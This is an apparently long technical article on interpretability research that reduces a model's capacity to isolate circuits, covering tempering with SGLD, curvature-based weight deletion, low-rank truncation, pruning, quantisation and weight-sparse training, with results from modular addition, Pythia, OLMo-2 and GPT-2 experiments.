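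At the Watanabe temperature, β is 1/log n, so t is (log n)/n, a little above the floor. With a million examples, t is about 0.000014, or 14 times the efficiency of one memorised example. Vaintrob interprets a measurement at this temperature as describing the least efficient circuit that still beats memorisation.

This makes the Watanabe temperature a poor default for isolating a circuit. It may remove memorised examples, but everything more efficient than the cutoff remains, including most of what confounds a typical target behaviour. The setting also comes from a theorem about the limit as n goes to infinity. Researchers often use other temperatures because the sampler behaves better at them, and Chen and Murfet point out that the theory allows this as long as β shrinks in proportion to 1/log n.

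### The test case of modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime, p. It makes a good test case because a network can either memorise the answers or learn a general method, and the two differ greatly in complexity. With p = 53, there are 53² = 2,809 pairs of numbers. If each memorised answer counts as one unit of complexity, the general circuit has a complexity of about p units.

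| Solution | Complexity | Pairs answered | Pairs per unit of complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One memorised pair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All pairs memorised | 2,809 | 2,809 | 1 |
| General circuit | about 53 | 2,809 | about 53 |

The general circuit is about 53 times as efficient as memorised pairs, which should leave a wide range of usable temperatures. If full accuracy counts as an improvement of 1, memorised pairs have an efficiency of 1/2,809 (0.0004) and the general circuit has one of 1/53 (0.019). The Watanabe temperature for 2,809 examples, 0.0028, falls between the two. These figures ignore constant factors, which could move any of them severalfold.

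At a hackathon in October 2023, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob trained single-layer networks of about 500 to 8,000 neurons on modular addition. They used SGLD to estimate each network's learning coefficient, a measure of its complexity, and averaged five runs for each prime modulus p. The estimates grew almost linearly with p and stayed within a factor of two of the theoretical value for a single general circuit. Making the network more than three times larger raised the estimates only slightly.

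For comparison, Panickssery and Vaintrob trained networks on random tables of answers, which contain no rule to learn. The estimates for these networks grew roughly with the square of p. Up to p = 25, they matched the number of memorised examples almost exactly, apart from a constant offset. The fit was worse for larger tables, which Panickssery and Vaintrob attributed to the networks being too small to memorise them fully.

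These results support the complexity figures in the table. They don't show how tempering affects the circuits, because the experiment didn't include a circuit analysis of tempered networks.

Such an analysis may miss backup circuits in the intact model. At the largest prime, different networks had learned between four and seven independent general circuits, yet their learning coefficients were all within about 10% of each other, at about double what one circuit would need. Panickssery and Vaintrob suggested that the sampled solutions might be those that keep at least two circuits working. If so, tempering can destroy the spare circuits without much effect on the loss. The reduced model would be easier to understand, but it would lack some of the intact model's backups, much like an account of the indirect object task that omits the backup name movers.

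### Order of learning and order of removal

Training tends to acquire simple circuits first, while tempering removes inefficient ones first. The network learns a memorised pair early because it is simple, but the pair is also inefficient and contributes so little that a slight rise in temperature removes it. The general circuit takes longer to learn because more of it has to be in place before it helps, but it persists to the highest temperature.

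An early checkpoint of a modular-addition network may contain memorised pairs and no general circuit, whereas a tempered copy of the finished network should contain the general circuit without the memorised pairs.

Complexity is only a rough guide to training order. *The generalization phase diagram* gives parity as the extreme case. The answer in a parity task depends on whether a hidden subset of the inputs contains an odd or even number of ones. An efficient general solution exists, but gradient descent can't find it in a reasonable time. What a network has already learned also matters. Dong found that, on a parity task, networks missing three parts of a five-part circuit took about as long to learn it as networks missing all three parts of a three-part circuit. The median times for circuits of three, four and five parts were 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps.

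### Does temperature only rescale the loss?

A commenter on *Memorization-generalization in practice* objected that changing the temperature just multiplies the loss by a constant, and that this doesn't change the learning coefficient. If so, measuring the coefficient at several temperatures couldn't reveal anything new.

The objection holds for the exact learning coefficient, which describes the limit where the tolerated rise in loss shrinks to zero. Doubling the loss makes the valley around w* steeper but leaves the exponent λ unchanged. However, an estimate at a nonzero temperature never reaches that limit. The pull towards w* also doesn't scale with β, so changing the temperature changes the balance between that pull and the loss.

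Ji and colleagues show the effect with a formula for a loss that is quadratic near the trained weights:

λ̂ = ½ Σ τr²μ_i / (1 + τr²μ_i)

Here τ is the inverse temperature nβ, r is the distance the pull allows in each direction (γ = 1/r²), and μ_i is the curvature of the loss in direction i. A direction contributes nearly one half if its curvature is well above 1/(τr²), and almost nothing if it is well below.

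For three directions with curvatures of 1,000, 1 and 0.001, and with r = 1, the estimate is 1.25 at τ = 1,000, 0.75 at τ = 1 and 0.25 at τ = 0.001. Lowering τ heats the model, and the flattest directions are the first to stop contributing to the estimate. The exact learning coefficient is 1.5 at all three values of τ, so the objection is correct, and so is the claim that the estimate depends on temperature.

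Chen and Murfet's theorem about small patterns in the data leads to a similar answer. It compares the estimate for the real data with the estimate for a simplified version that lacks the weakest patterns. If leaving those patterns out changes the loss by at most B, the estimate can shift by up to about 2B/t, plus an allowance for changes in the gradient. For B = 0.001, 2B/t is 2 at t = 0.001 and 0.02 at t = 0.1, so the weakest patterns can affect the estimate less as the temperature t rises.

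However, the theorem requires the pull towards w* to be stronger than the loss's own restoring force in every direction. In Ji and colleagues' formula, this means every τr²μ_i must be below 1, so even the steepest direction counts for less than half of its full value. The theorem therefore applies to samples that stay very close to the trained weights, and a heavily degraded model may not meet the condition.

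Vaintrob predicts that, for simple tasks, the learning coefficient will stay flat over a range of temperatures and then jump. Each jump would mark the point where tempering has removed every circuit of one efficiency and starts removing those of the next. The length of each flat stretch would show how much the circuits removed during it had together improved the loss.

Ji and colleagues' measurements of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, show no such steps. They calculated the curvatures for each of its 144 attention heads and MLPs at 154 stages of training, using a task in which the model closes nested brackets. There was no gap between large and small curvatures. As τr² rose from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the estimate grew smoothly, roughly in proportion to τr² raised to the power 0.6. Many small steps would merge into such a slope, so the result doesn't refute a prediction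 about toy tasks. But it does make it unlikely that researchers can use a plot of the learning coefficient against temperature to decide where to stop in a language model.

### When the sampler fails

All of this assumes that SGLD samples from the tempered distribution. Ji and colleagues tested this assumption on Pythia-1B, using five single components and the full model at four stages of training. With the standard settings and the smaller of two step sizes, the weights typically moved by about three times their usual magnitude within 160 steps. None of the 48 chains (separate random walks) stayed where the model's predictions were close to the original.

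Most of the estimated learning coefficients were also negative. This can't happen if the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss, because all the sampled weights would then have a higher loss. The sampler had in effect fine-tuned the model on the bracket data, which lowered the loss.

Much hotter settings failed in another way. At nβ = 1.77, the full model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the roughly 10.83 expected from guessing at random among its 50,304 tokens. When Ji and colleagues repeated the run with the same noise but no gradient term, the loss was 11.59, so the gradient had lowered the loss only slightly. A far stronger pull towards w* kept the loss at 1.41, but that pull then determined the samples almost entirely, and they amounted to the trained weights plus Gaussian noise.

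Capacity reduction aims for a worse model, so leaving the region of unchanged predictions is acceptable in itself. But a sampler can make the model worse without first removing the inefficient circuits. The run without a gradient term is a useful control. If it damages the model about as much as the real run does, the real run's damage comes from noise rather than tempering.

The loss should also have levelled off before anyone uses the samples. In about 90% of Ji and colleagues' largest set of runs on single components, the loss was still rising during the final 60 draws. They also ran a more careful sampler that computed exact gradients and compared four chains for each setting. Only 405 of 630 comparisons passed the tests for agreement between chains. The failures were mostly at low temperatures, where steep directions force the sampler to take tiny steps, and in MLPs whose weights had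 moved far from their trained values.

Minibatches cause a further error, because the gradient from a small batch differs randomly from the gradient on all the data, and the formula doesn't account for this noise. Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*, estimate the extra noise for each weight and inject that much less of their own. They also give each weight an artificial mass, and make weights with noisy gradients heavier so that those weights respond less to each batch. The minibatch noise then remains a small part of the total.

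Zambon and colleagues checked their sampler against hybrid Monte Carlo, a slow method that gives correct samples if it runs for long enough, and applied it to networks with over a million parameters. In their tests, networks sampled at intermediate temperatures performed best on new data, about as well as networks trained in the ordinary way. This is consistent with the idea that moderate temperatures remove memorised detail but preserve the general rule. But the networks had only three layers and sorted noisy copies of random patterns, a much simpler setting than a language model a thousand times the size.

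### Dropout and other training noise

Dong argues that three settings that already affect the randomness of training do not act like a temperature: batch size, learning rate and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step.

A source of noise qualifies in Dong's test only if it is equally strong in every direction and does not depend on the network's current state. Injected Gaussian noise meets both requirements by design. Minibatch noise comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples, so it is concentrated in certain directions and fades as the model fits its data. In small transformers, its strength differed by a factor of 2.5 between networks that had learned the task and networks still stuck on it, and for dropout the factor was 72. All six settings or combinations of settings that Dong tested, including weight decay, failed.

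Dong reports that dropout damaged circuits with many parts about 2.7 times as much as circuits with few. If one missing part disables the whole circuit, a circuit with more parts is more likely to fail. With 10% dropout, for example, all the parts of a two-part circuit are active 81% of the time, compared with 53% for a six-part circuit. A useful general circuit with many parts could therefore break before a memorised fact that depends on only one or two, when researchers usually want the opposite.

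The figure of 2.7 is uncertain. Dong's toy tasks nominally had two to four parts, but when one task required adding three or more earlier tokens, networks learned a shortcut with only two parts. Dong withdrew another estimate for this reason. If the dropout comparison has the same flaw, the circuits may have differed less in size than their nominal part counts. The argument that dropout isn't a temperature doesn't depend on this figure.

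### What noise does to circuits

*Interpreting Complexity* provides the clearest evidence that tempering affects memorised material most. A small network learned to recognise handwritten digits from a training set in which 10% of the images had been given wrong labels. No general rule would produce those labels, so the network had to memorise them. At first it had a low loss on both kinds of image. Within a few sampling steps, the loss on the mislabelled images had risen above the loss on the rest. A simple classifier could identify the mislabelled images with over 95% accuracy from how each image's loss changed during sampling.

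In the same experiment, the researchers also grouped digits by how their losses changed. Images with the same label fell into tight groups, but this also happened in the control, an untrained network with no circuits for recognising digits, probably because random noise raises or lowers the score for a whole label at once. Groupings of this kind need to be compared with those from an untrained network before they are treated as evidence of shared circuits.

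Ji and colleagues ablated components of Pythia-1B and found a bracket-matching circuit of 26 heads and MLPs. They also estimated a learning coefficient for every component by perturbing only that component's weights. Components with higher coefficients tended to matter more under ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Perturbing one component at a time can also miss redundancy, as single ablations do. The eight heads in the first layer compensate for one another, so removing all of them does far more damage than the individual removals would suggest. Ji and colleagues found the circuit in the unperturbed model, so their results don't show whether it would survive tempering.

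Dong's experiments with injected noise come closer to answering that question. Dong continued training while adding Gaussian noise to every weight at each step, as in SGLD but without a pull back to the starting weights. The experiments targeted induction, in which a model continues patterns from earlier in the text. Induction requires both an induction head and a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records what came before each token. In Pythia models of three sizes, a noise temperature of 0.001 stopped induction but left the previous-token head working. The previous-token head tolerated 5.3 to 6.4 times as much noise as the induction head.

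Dong explains this with a weakest-link rule, under which a circuit fails as soon as its most fragile connection does. Under the efficiency rule, by contrast, a fragile circuit would survive if it improved the loss enough. The two rules don't entirely conflict, because Dong found that the noise level at which a circuit failed was 3 to 8 times higher with some training data than with others. The efficiency rule would predict this if the circuit improved the loss more on the data that let it withstand more noise. But under the weakest-link rule, a long circuit such as the one for indirect objects may be hard to isolate, because noise might destroy the connections between its simpler parts while leaving those parts in place.

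The previous-token head, which is part of the induction circuit, forms earlier in training than induction does and survives more noise. An early checkpoint and a noisy model would therefore both keep the head and lose induction, so combining the two methods wouldn't isolate induction any better than using one.

In Dong's toy networks, an existing circuit survived at temperatures from 0.03 to 0.05, but a new one couldn't form. Survival in that range may therefore depend on where the sampler started. Heating a second copy past the range and cooling it again would show whether the circuit returns. On real text, long exposure to noise left the weights 5 to 24 times their normal size, and the models didn't recover when the noise stopped. This is a good reason to keep the pull towards w*.

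None of these experiments identifies a circuit in a tempered model and compares it with the circuit in the intact one, so they do not test the central promise of tempering. Modular addition would be a natural place to start, because researchers can recognise its general circuits by the near-perfect circles they form in the network's representation of numbers. They could train a network that has both memorised pairs and general circuits, heat it in steps, and count how many of each remain at each temperature.

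## Deleting the parts of the weights that matter least

Tempering moves a model's weights furthest in flat directions, where a change hardly affects the loss. A researcher can instead calculate which directions are flat and set the weights along them to zero. This produces one fixed reduced model rather than many random samples, and it needs no sampler, which could fail.

### Ranking directions by curvature

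Curvature measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Moving the weights a small distance s in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cs². In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues delete the directions with the lowest curvature.

Exact curvature is infeasible to compute for large models because it requires a number for every pair of weights. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 40 million weights, so the full table would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller matrices, with 116 million entries in total for this example. The procedure for a weight matrix W has four steps.

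1. Run the model on ordinary text. At each position, record the inputs *a* that enter W and the gradients *g* of the loss with respect to W's outputs. Average their products to get A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ].
2. Find the eigenvectors of A and G. These are perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue that shows how large the inputs (for A) or gradients (for G) typically are along it.
3. Rewrite W in these directions as C = U_GᵀWU_A, where the columns of U_G and U_A are the eigenvectors. The entry C_ij is the strength with which W turns input direction j into output direction i.
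4. Multiply the two eigenvalues of each pair, λ_i from G and μ_j from A, to get the pair's curvature mass. Keep the pairs with the highest mass until they make up a chosen share of the total, set the other entries of C to zero, and convert back to ordinary weights.

The share of the total mass we keep controls the complexity. Suppose that G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 3 and 1. Each pair's mass is the product of its two eigenvalues, so the four pairs have masses of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. A threshold of 60% requires a mass of 12, so the first pair is enough. A threshold of 80% requires 16, so we need the first two.

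The ranking ignores the size of the entries in C. Under the same approximation, deleting an entry raises the loss by about ½λ_iμ_jC_ij². Deleting an entry of 6 for the pair with mass 1 would therefore raise the loss by about 18, while deleting an entry of 2 for the pair with mass 4 would raise it by only about 8. At the 80% threshold, the method would still delete the first entry and keep the second.

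### Why memorised examples look flat

Deleting the low-curvature parts of the weights seems backwards at first. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, use high curvature as a sign that a network has memorised a training image. They measure how the loss on a single image responds to changes in that image, but the reasoning also applies to weights, because a memorised answer depends on an exact match and a small disturbance breaks it.

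K-FAC averages curvature over many examples, which reverses the pattern. If a model memorises 10,000 examples, each along its own direction in the weights, a direction might have a curvature of 100 for its own example and zero for the others. Its average curvature would then be 0.01. A general mechanism with a curvature of 1 on every example would average 1, a hundred times as much. Ranking the two by circuit efficiency would give the same order, since a memorised example helps with only one input.

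By the same arithmetic, a quotation that appears 200 times among the 10,000 examples would have an average curvature of 2 and would rank above the general mechanism. Often-repeated text may therefore remain after a deletion that removes rarer memorised text.

Merullo and colleagues checked the pattern in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. In one layer, the half of the input directions with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text. The tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text than to memorised passages.

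### What disappears first

Merullo and colleagues measured memorisation with training passages that OLMo-2 7B could recite, meaning that it produced the next 48 tokens exactly when given 64. They then deleted low-curvature directions from MLP matrices in three layers, keeping 60% of the curvature mass. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the loss rose by 0.18.

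Other abilities suffered to very different degrees.

| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts, with no source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model retained common facts longer than less common ones. Its accuracy on countries' largest cities changed little, while its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

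Deleting weights can impair one step of a task while leaving the others intact. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Asked for the total, the intact and reduced models both planned the solution correctly, worked out 80 and 160, and wrote the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The intact model then correctly answered 260, but the reduced model answered 220. Across GSM8K, the full set of such problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%.

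A researcher studying how the model plans its way through a word problem might find this reduced model useful. It is less suited to studying addition, because the deletion damages that ability first. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model recalls memorised answers to arithmetic problems or computes them with a precise mechanism that uses rarely needed directions, because low curvature alone doesn't distinguish the two.

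The scores above 100% also need careful interpretation. Accuracy on evaluating logical expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, and Merullo and colleagues illustrate the gain with the expression "False or not (True) and False". The reduced model correctly answered False, and the intact model didn't. But the reduced model grouped the terms in the wrong order and evaluated one part incorrectly. The first mistake kept the second from changing the answer, so at least in this case, the correct answer didn't come from better logic.

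For a cleaner test, Merullo and colleagues used mislabelled images, as *Interpreting Complexity* did with handwritten digits. They gave random labels to 10% of the photographs used to train a vision transformer, an image classifier with 86 million parameters. The intact model reproduced 81.6% of the false labels. After they deleted the parts of the weights that mattered least in its first and last MLP blocks, it reproduced 3.5% of them and gave the true label for 66.5% of those images, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 77.2% for a model trained without false labels. The intact model must already have contained the general mechanism, with the memorised labels overriding it.

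Some of the memorised text that the deletion suppresses can still be recovered. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompt, the reduced language model could recite an average of 13.3 tokens of memorised text, up from 6.6. They also used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, so the procedure only partly meets Vaintrob's condition that a degradation should not be designed around the result.

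*Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Goodfire's summary of its own research, raises the possibility of restoring useful abilities through further training after the deletion. That might repair a product, but the retrained ability could use a new mechanism and reveal little about the original one.

*CrispEdit* (2026) uses the same approximation to confine edits to low-curvature directions, so that the edits interfere less with what the model can already do. But the losses in arithmetic and rare facts suggest that the model relies on those directions for some of its abilities.

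### Low-rank truncation

Low-rank truncation is a simpler method that needs no data. It uses singular value decomposition to write a weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. It then deletes the weakest pieces.

A piece's strength in the weights is different from its importance to the loss. Suppose a matrix has a piece of strength 5 for an input direction that almost never occurs, and a piece of strength 1 for one that occurs in every sentence. Truncation would delete the weaker piece first, while curvature-based deletion would probably start with the stronger one.

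The two methods had similar results on several of Merullo and colleagues' measures. The quotations in the table are famous historical ones that were not used to choose the settings.

| Measure | Intact | Curvature | Low rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited, 7B model | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Quotations recited, 7B model | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% |
| Perplexity, 7B model | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 |
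| Quotations recited, 1B model | 98.5% | 27.7% | 39.6% |
| Perplexity, 1B model | 23.2 | 26.5 | 26.9 |
| False image labels reproduced | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| True labels given to those images | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

Merullo and colleagues suggest, but didn't directly test, that the strongest pieces of a matrix may line up with its most common inputs, which would make the two rankings largely agree. Curvature has a clear advantage in the image classifier and in the smaller language model's quotations, but truncation is a reasonable first attempt on a large language model. The task-by-task comparison didn't include truncation, however, so it may not spare reasoning in the same way.

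A third method, BalancedSubnet, trains a mask to remove a given list of passages. It reduced recitation of similar passages to 6.0%, but the model still recited 60% of the quotations. Choosing what to delete based on particular examples mostly removes those examples and similar ones.

### Two older pruning experiments

Earlier pruning methods deleted whole neurons or individual weights. Two experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but each tested an assumption behind capacity reduction.

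In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo p with some false answers in the training data. One network trained with 35% false answers reproduced nearly every training answer, including the false ones, and was also close to 100% accurate on new problems. The general method for this task uses weights that rise and fall in regular waves, so Doshi and colleagues scored each neuron by how concentrated its weights were on a single frequency, from 1/p for weights spread evenly over all frequencies to 1 for weights on just one.

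The neurons fell into two groups. Deleting the lowest-scoring neurons first made the network forget the false answers while it continued to solve new problems, and deleting the highest-scoring ones first had the opposite effect. The memorised cases and the general circuit occupied largely separate neurons, which is ideal for capacity reduction. But the score works only because researchers already know what the general circuit looks like, so it isn't available to someone searching for an unknown circuit. In a language model, the two kinds of mechanism may well share neurons.

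Doshi and colleagues also found that training with dropout left almost no memorising neurons. This seems to conflict with Dong's finding that dropout does more damage to circuits with many parts. A likely explanation is that many neurons in these networks do nearly the same job, so the general circuit can lose some of them and still work.

The other experiment tested whether pruning makes a network easier to understand. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights from ResNet-50, an image classifier, and retrained it from an early stage of training each time. They then counted the units that responded to a recognisable concept, such as a texture or type of object. The count held steady until only 16.8% of the weights remained, and fell only slightly until more than 90% had been removed. It began to decline at about the same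 point as accuracy.

Pruning therefore neither harmed nor improved this measure of interpretability, but many individual units changed. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those responded to the same concept as before, so only a little over half had kept their meaning. Some units had probably learned something new, since the network had retrained almost from the start. The experiment counted concepts and didn't look for circuits, so it can't show whether the connections between units became simpler.

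### Compressibility as a measure of complexity

The amount of deletion that a model tolerates is itself informative. If a network uses only a small part of its capacity, a researcher should be able to remove a lot before the loss rises by a fixed amount. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* connects this idea to the learning coefficient λ, which otherwise requires a sampler to estimate. For a model with d weights and a tolerated rise in loss of ε, the number of bits needed for each weight is roughly

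b ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

A model whose weights all matter separately has a learning coefficient of λ = d/2 and needs about 4 bits per weight when ε = 1/256. A model with half that learning coefficient needs about 2 bits per weight at the same ε.

The experiments used Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at various stages of training. They measured how coarsely each saved model's weights could be rounded (quantisation) before the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, models with a higher learning coefficient needed finer rounding, and the relationship was nearly linear (R² = 0.98).

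Other ways of reducing the models gave less clear results. The models mostly became less tolerant of low-rank truncation as the learning coefficient rose, but in the largest model this tolerance levelled off late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight had the expected effect, while adding noise of the same size to every weight gave more complicated results, probably because the weights change in size during training. Removing attention heads at random and then retraining for 1,000 steps produced such irregular loss curves that the comparison with the learning coefficient was abandoned.

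The linear relationship between the learning coefficient and the required precision is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rise during training and would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Still, rounding takes little compute, and researchers can use it to check effective complexity without the sampler problems Ji and colleagues found.

### Which inputs a compressed model fails on

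Pruning can change a model's predictions on more inputs than the drop in average accuracy suggests. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 image classifiers at each of several levels of pruning. For every test image, they compared the most common prediction of the pruned models with that of the unpruned ones. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy fell 4.1 points, from 76.7% to 72.6%, but the most common prediction changed on 10.3% of the images.

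Those images were difficult even for the unpruned models, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all images. Human reviewers judged that 43.6% of the affected images required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 8.9% of the others. They also found a wrong or inadequate label on 20.1% of the affected images, compared with 8.9% of the others.

The effect is clear only for heavy pruning. At 90% pruning, accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes shifted significantly relative to the overall average. At 30%, 68 classes did, but about 50 would by chance at a 5% significance threshold. The most aggressive form of rounding to eight-bit integers affected 119 classes.

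If the target behaviour is itself rare, heavy pruning may remove it along with the confounders.

The labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" are too broad to predict what a given deletion will remove. *UniComp* (2026) found that when language models underwent standard pruning and quantisation, their scores held up well on knowledge tests but fell substantially on reasoning tests, which seems at first to contradict Merullo and colleagues' ordering of tasks. But the reasoning tests include GSM8K and another set of maths problems, and arithmetic also suffered badly under curvature-based deletion. The knowledge tests include multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, and a model may still recognise a fact after damage that prevents it from producing that fact.

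Many pruning methods try to preserve a model's activations on a sample of text, so the choice of text matters too. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (Lucas, Behdin and colleagues, 2025) found that this sample often represents the prompts but not the long reasoning that a reasoning model writes. Adding the model's own reasoning to the sample made the pruned model considerably better.

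Pruning can change how a model reaches its answers even when its accuracy barely drops. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned model lost only 1.9 points on GSM8K, but the average length of its reasoning rose from 386 to 799 tokens. On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, it lost 14 points. A researcher who checked only GSM8K accuracy could wrongly conclude that pruning had not changed the model's behaviour.

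### How a simplified model can mislead

A reduced model may match the intact one on every prompt the researcher tries and still work differently on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with small transformers that matched brackets. The training sentences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model had to find the most recent one still open, which could be far back in the sentence.

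Friedman and colleagues simplified the attention head that finds the open bracket by projecting the vectors it uses to compare positions onto a few main directions. This amounts to low-rank truncation of the head's activations. With only four directions, the simplified model gave almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

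A bracket and its partner always have an even number of positions between their changes in depth, so whether the depth is odd or even is a useful clue. The errors suggest that the main directions captured this clue and the approximate depth, but lost some of the detail needed to tell similar depths apart. Familiar sentences rarely required that detail, so an explanation based on the simplified model would have been accurate for the test sentences but wrong about how the original model generalises.

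Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to the position with the highest attention weight, instead of spreading its attention over several. On sentences nested more deeply than any in training, the simplified model slightly outperformed the original, which scored about 75%.

A larger experiment used models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals better on Java than on programming languages the models had not seen. The gap was widest for tasks that require exact copying. Simplifying one head, which appeared to be an induction head, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in other languages. The models were small, and the experiments simplified one component at a time, so the results don't show how large the gap would be for a whole circuit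 in a large language model.

Pruning can also reverse a circuit's output without removing any of its heads. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, made 12 pruned versions of GPT-2 small and tested them on the indirect object task. Deleting the 30% of MLP neurons with the smallest input weights left all 26 heads of the circuit in place, but accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The name mover heads still copied names, but usually the wrong one. One of them placed 60% of its attention on the repeated name and 12% on the correct name.

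Deleting 70% of the neurons brought accuracy back up to 42.2%, but only because the misleading signal had faded. Overall loss did not track accuracy. Randomly deleting 30% of the heads raised perplexity from 11.5 to 140.1, compared with 74.6 for the neuron deletion, but left accuracy at 36.4%.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the reversal to the removal of the largest neurons, but they describe a procedure that removes the smallest, so the cause is unclear. They also used a single random seed and didn't retrain the models, whose loss had risen about ten times as much as in Merullo and colleagues' edit. Even so, the result shows that counting a circuit's surviving components can't establish that the circuit still works.

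Small changes can also have hidden effects. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) examines these effects with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into features meant to represent single concepts. The autoencoder is trained on the intact model and then kept fixed, so any change in a feature reflects a change in the compressed model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison of this kind in which rounding a model's weights to seven bits damaged 18.7% of its active features while slightly improving its perplexity.

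Gupta and colleagues showed that a behaviour can persist after its circuit is disabled. They switched off the heads that retrieve the correct name in Pythia models of different sizes, and compared the models at the point where the heads' lost contribution to the logit difference was 0.5. In the 410-million-parameter model, other components more than made up for the loss, so the logit difference rose slightly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it fell by 0.38.

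Much of the compensation in the small model came from heads that normally lower the score of the correct name. With a weaker signal to act on, they lowered it less. Compression had a similar effect: when ten retrieval heads in the small model were rounded in a deliberately crude way, their contribution fell by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. Target accuracy could therefore hold steady across several capacity settings while the circuit under study breaks down. Measuring each head's contribution at every setting would reveal this compensation.

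## Training a model with few connections from the start

Deleting parts of a finished model can't separate concepts that training has already packed into the same neurons. Researchers can instead limit the number of connections during training, so that the model has to learn every behaviour under that limit. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in November 2025 with small language models that predict Python code. Each neuron in these weight-sparse models connects to a few dozen others, compared with thousands in an ordinary, or dense, model.

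OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes giving a model many more neurons but far fewer connections for each. The extra neurons leave room for concepts to have their own neurons. Having fewer connections makes it harder for one neuron to serve many behaviours, since each behaviour would need its own inputs and outputs.

A model trained this way is a new model, not a cut-down copy of an existing one, so any circuit found in it describes only that model. Researchers need separate evidence to say that another model does the task the same way.

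### Keeping most weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, which are the individual numbers that components read and write.

1. The optimiser updates all the weights as usual, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the procedure keeps the *k* weights that are furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights, which are currently 0.8, −0.5, 0 and 0. An update changes them to 0.7, −0.2, −0.4 and 0.05. The procedure keeps 0.7 and −0.4, so the third connection replaces the second. Training therefore determines which connections the model has as well as how strong they are.

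Training starts with a dense model, and *k* falls steadily over the first half of the run (over the first 80% for the largest, sparsest models). The learning rate includes a factor of 1/√k, because sparser models need larger updates. When only one weight in 100 remains, this factor has grown tenfold, and a neuron with 2,048 possible inputs keeps about 20 of them. The procedure also leaves every neuron at least four nonzero weights to stop neurons from becoming permanently inactive. Gao and colleagues found that this rule made the loss worse, and they weren't sure they would use it again.

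At several points in each layer, a separate rule keeps only the quarter of the activations that are furthest from zero. Some activation sparsity improved the results, but too much made them worse.

The models also have a bigram table, a dense matrix that adjusts the score of every possible next token according to the current one. It has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, one of each per token in the vocabulary. The table stores simple token-pair statistics so that the sparse weights don't have to. This keeps a likely confounder separate from the sparse weights, in a part of the model that researchers can easily inspect.

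### Cutting the model down to one task

Even a weight-sparse model does many things, so Gao and colleagues still had to find the part responsible for each target behaviour. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, the model has to close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

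They then searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do each task. A node here is much smaller than an attention head. It can be one MLP neuron, one channel of a head's queries, keys or values, or one residual channel where a block reads from or writes to it.

Each node gets an adjustable number between −1 and 1. The search includes the node when the number is positive and removes it otherwise, for every prompt and every position in the text. As in Edge Pruning, the model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts these numbers, here to minimise

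task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

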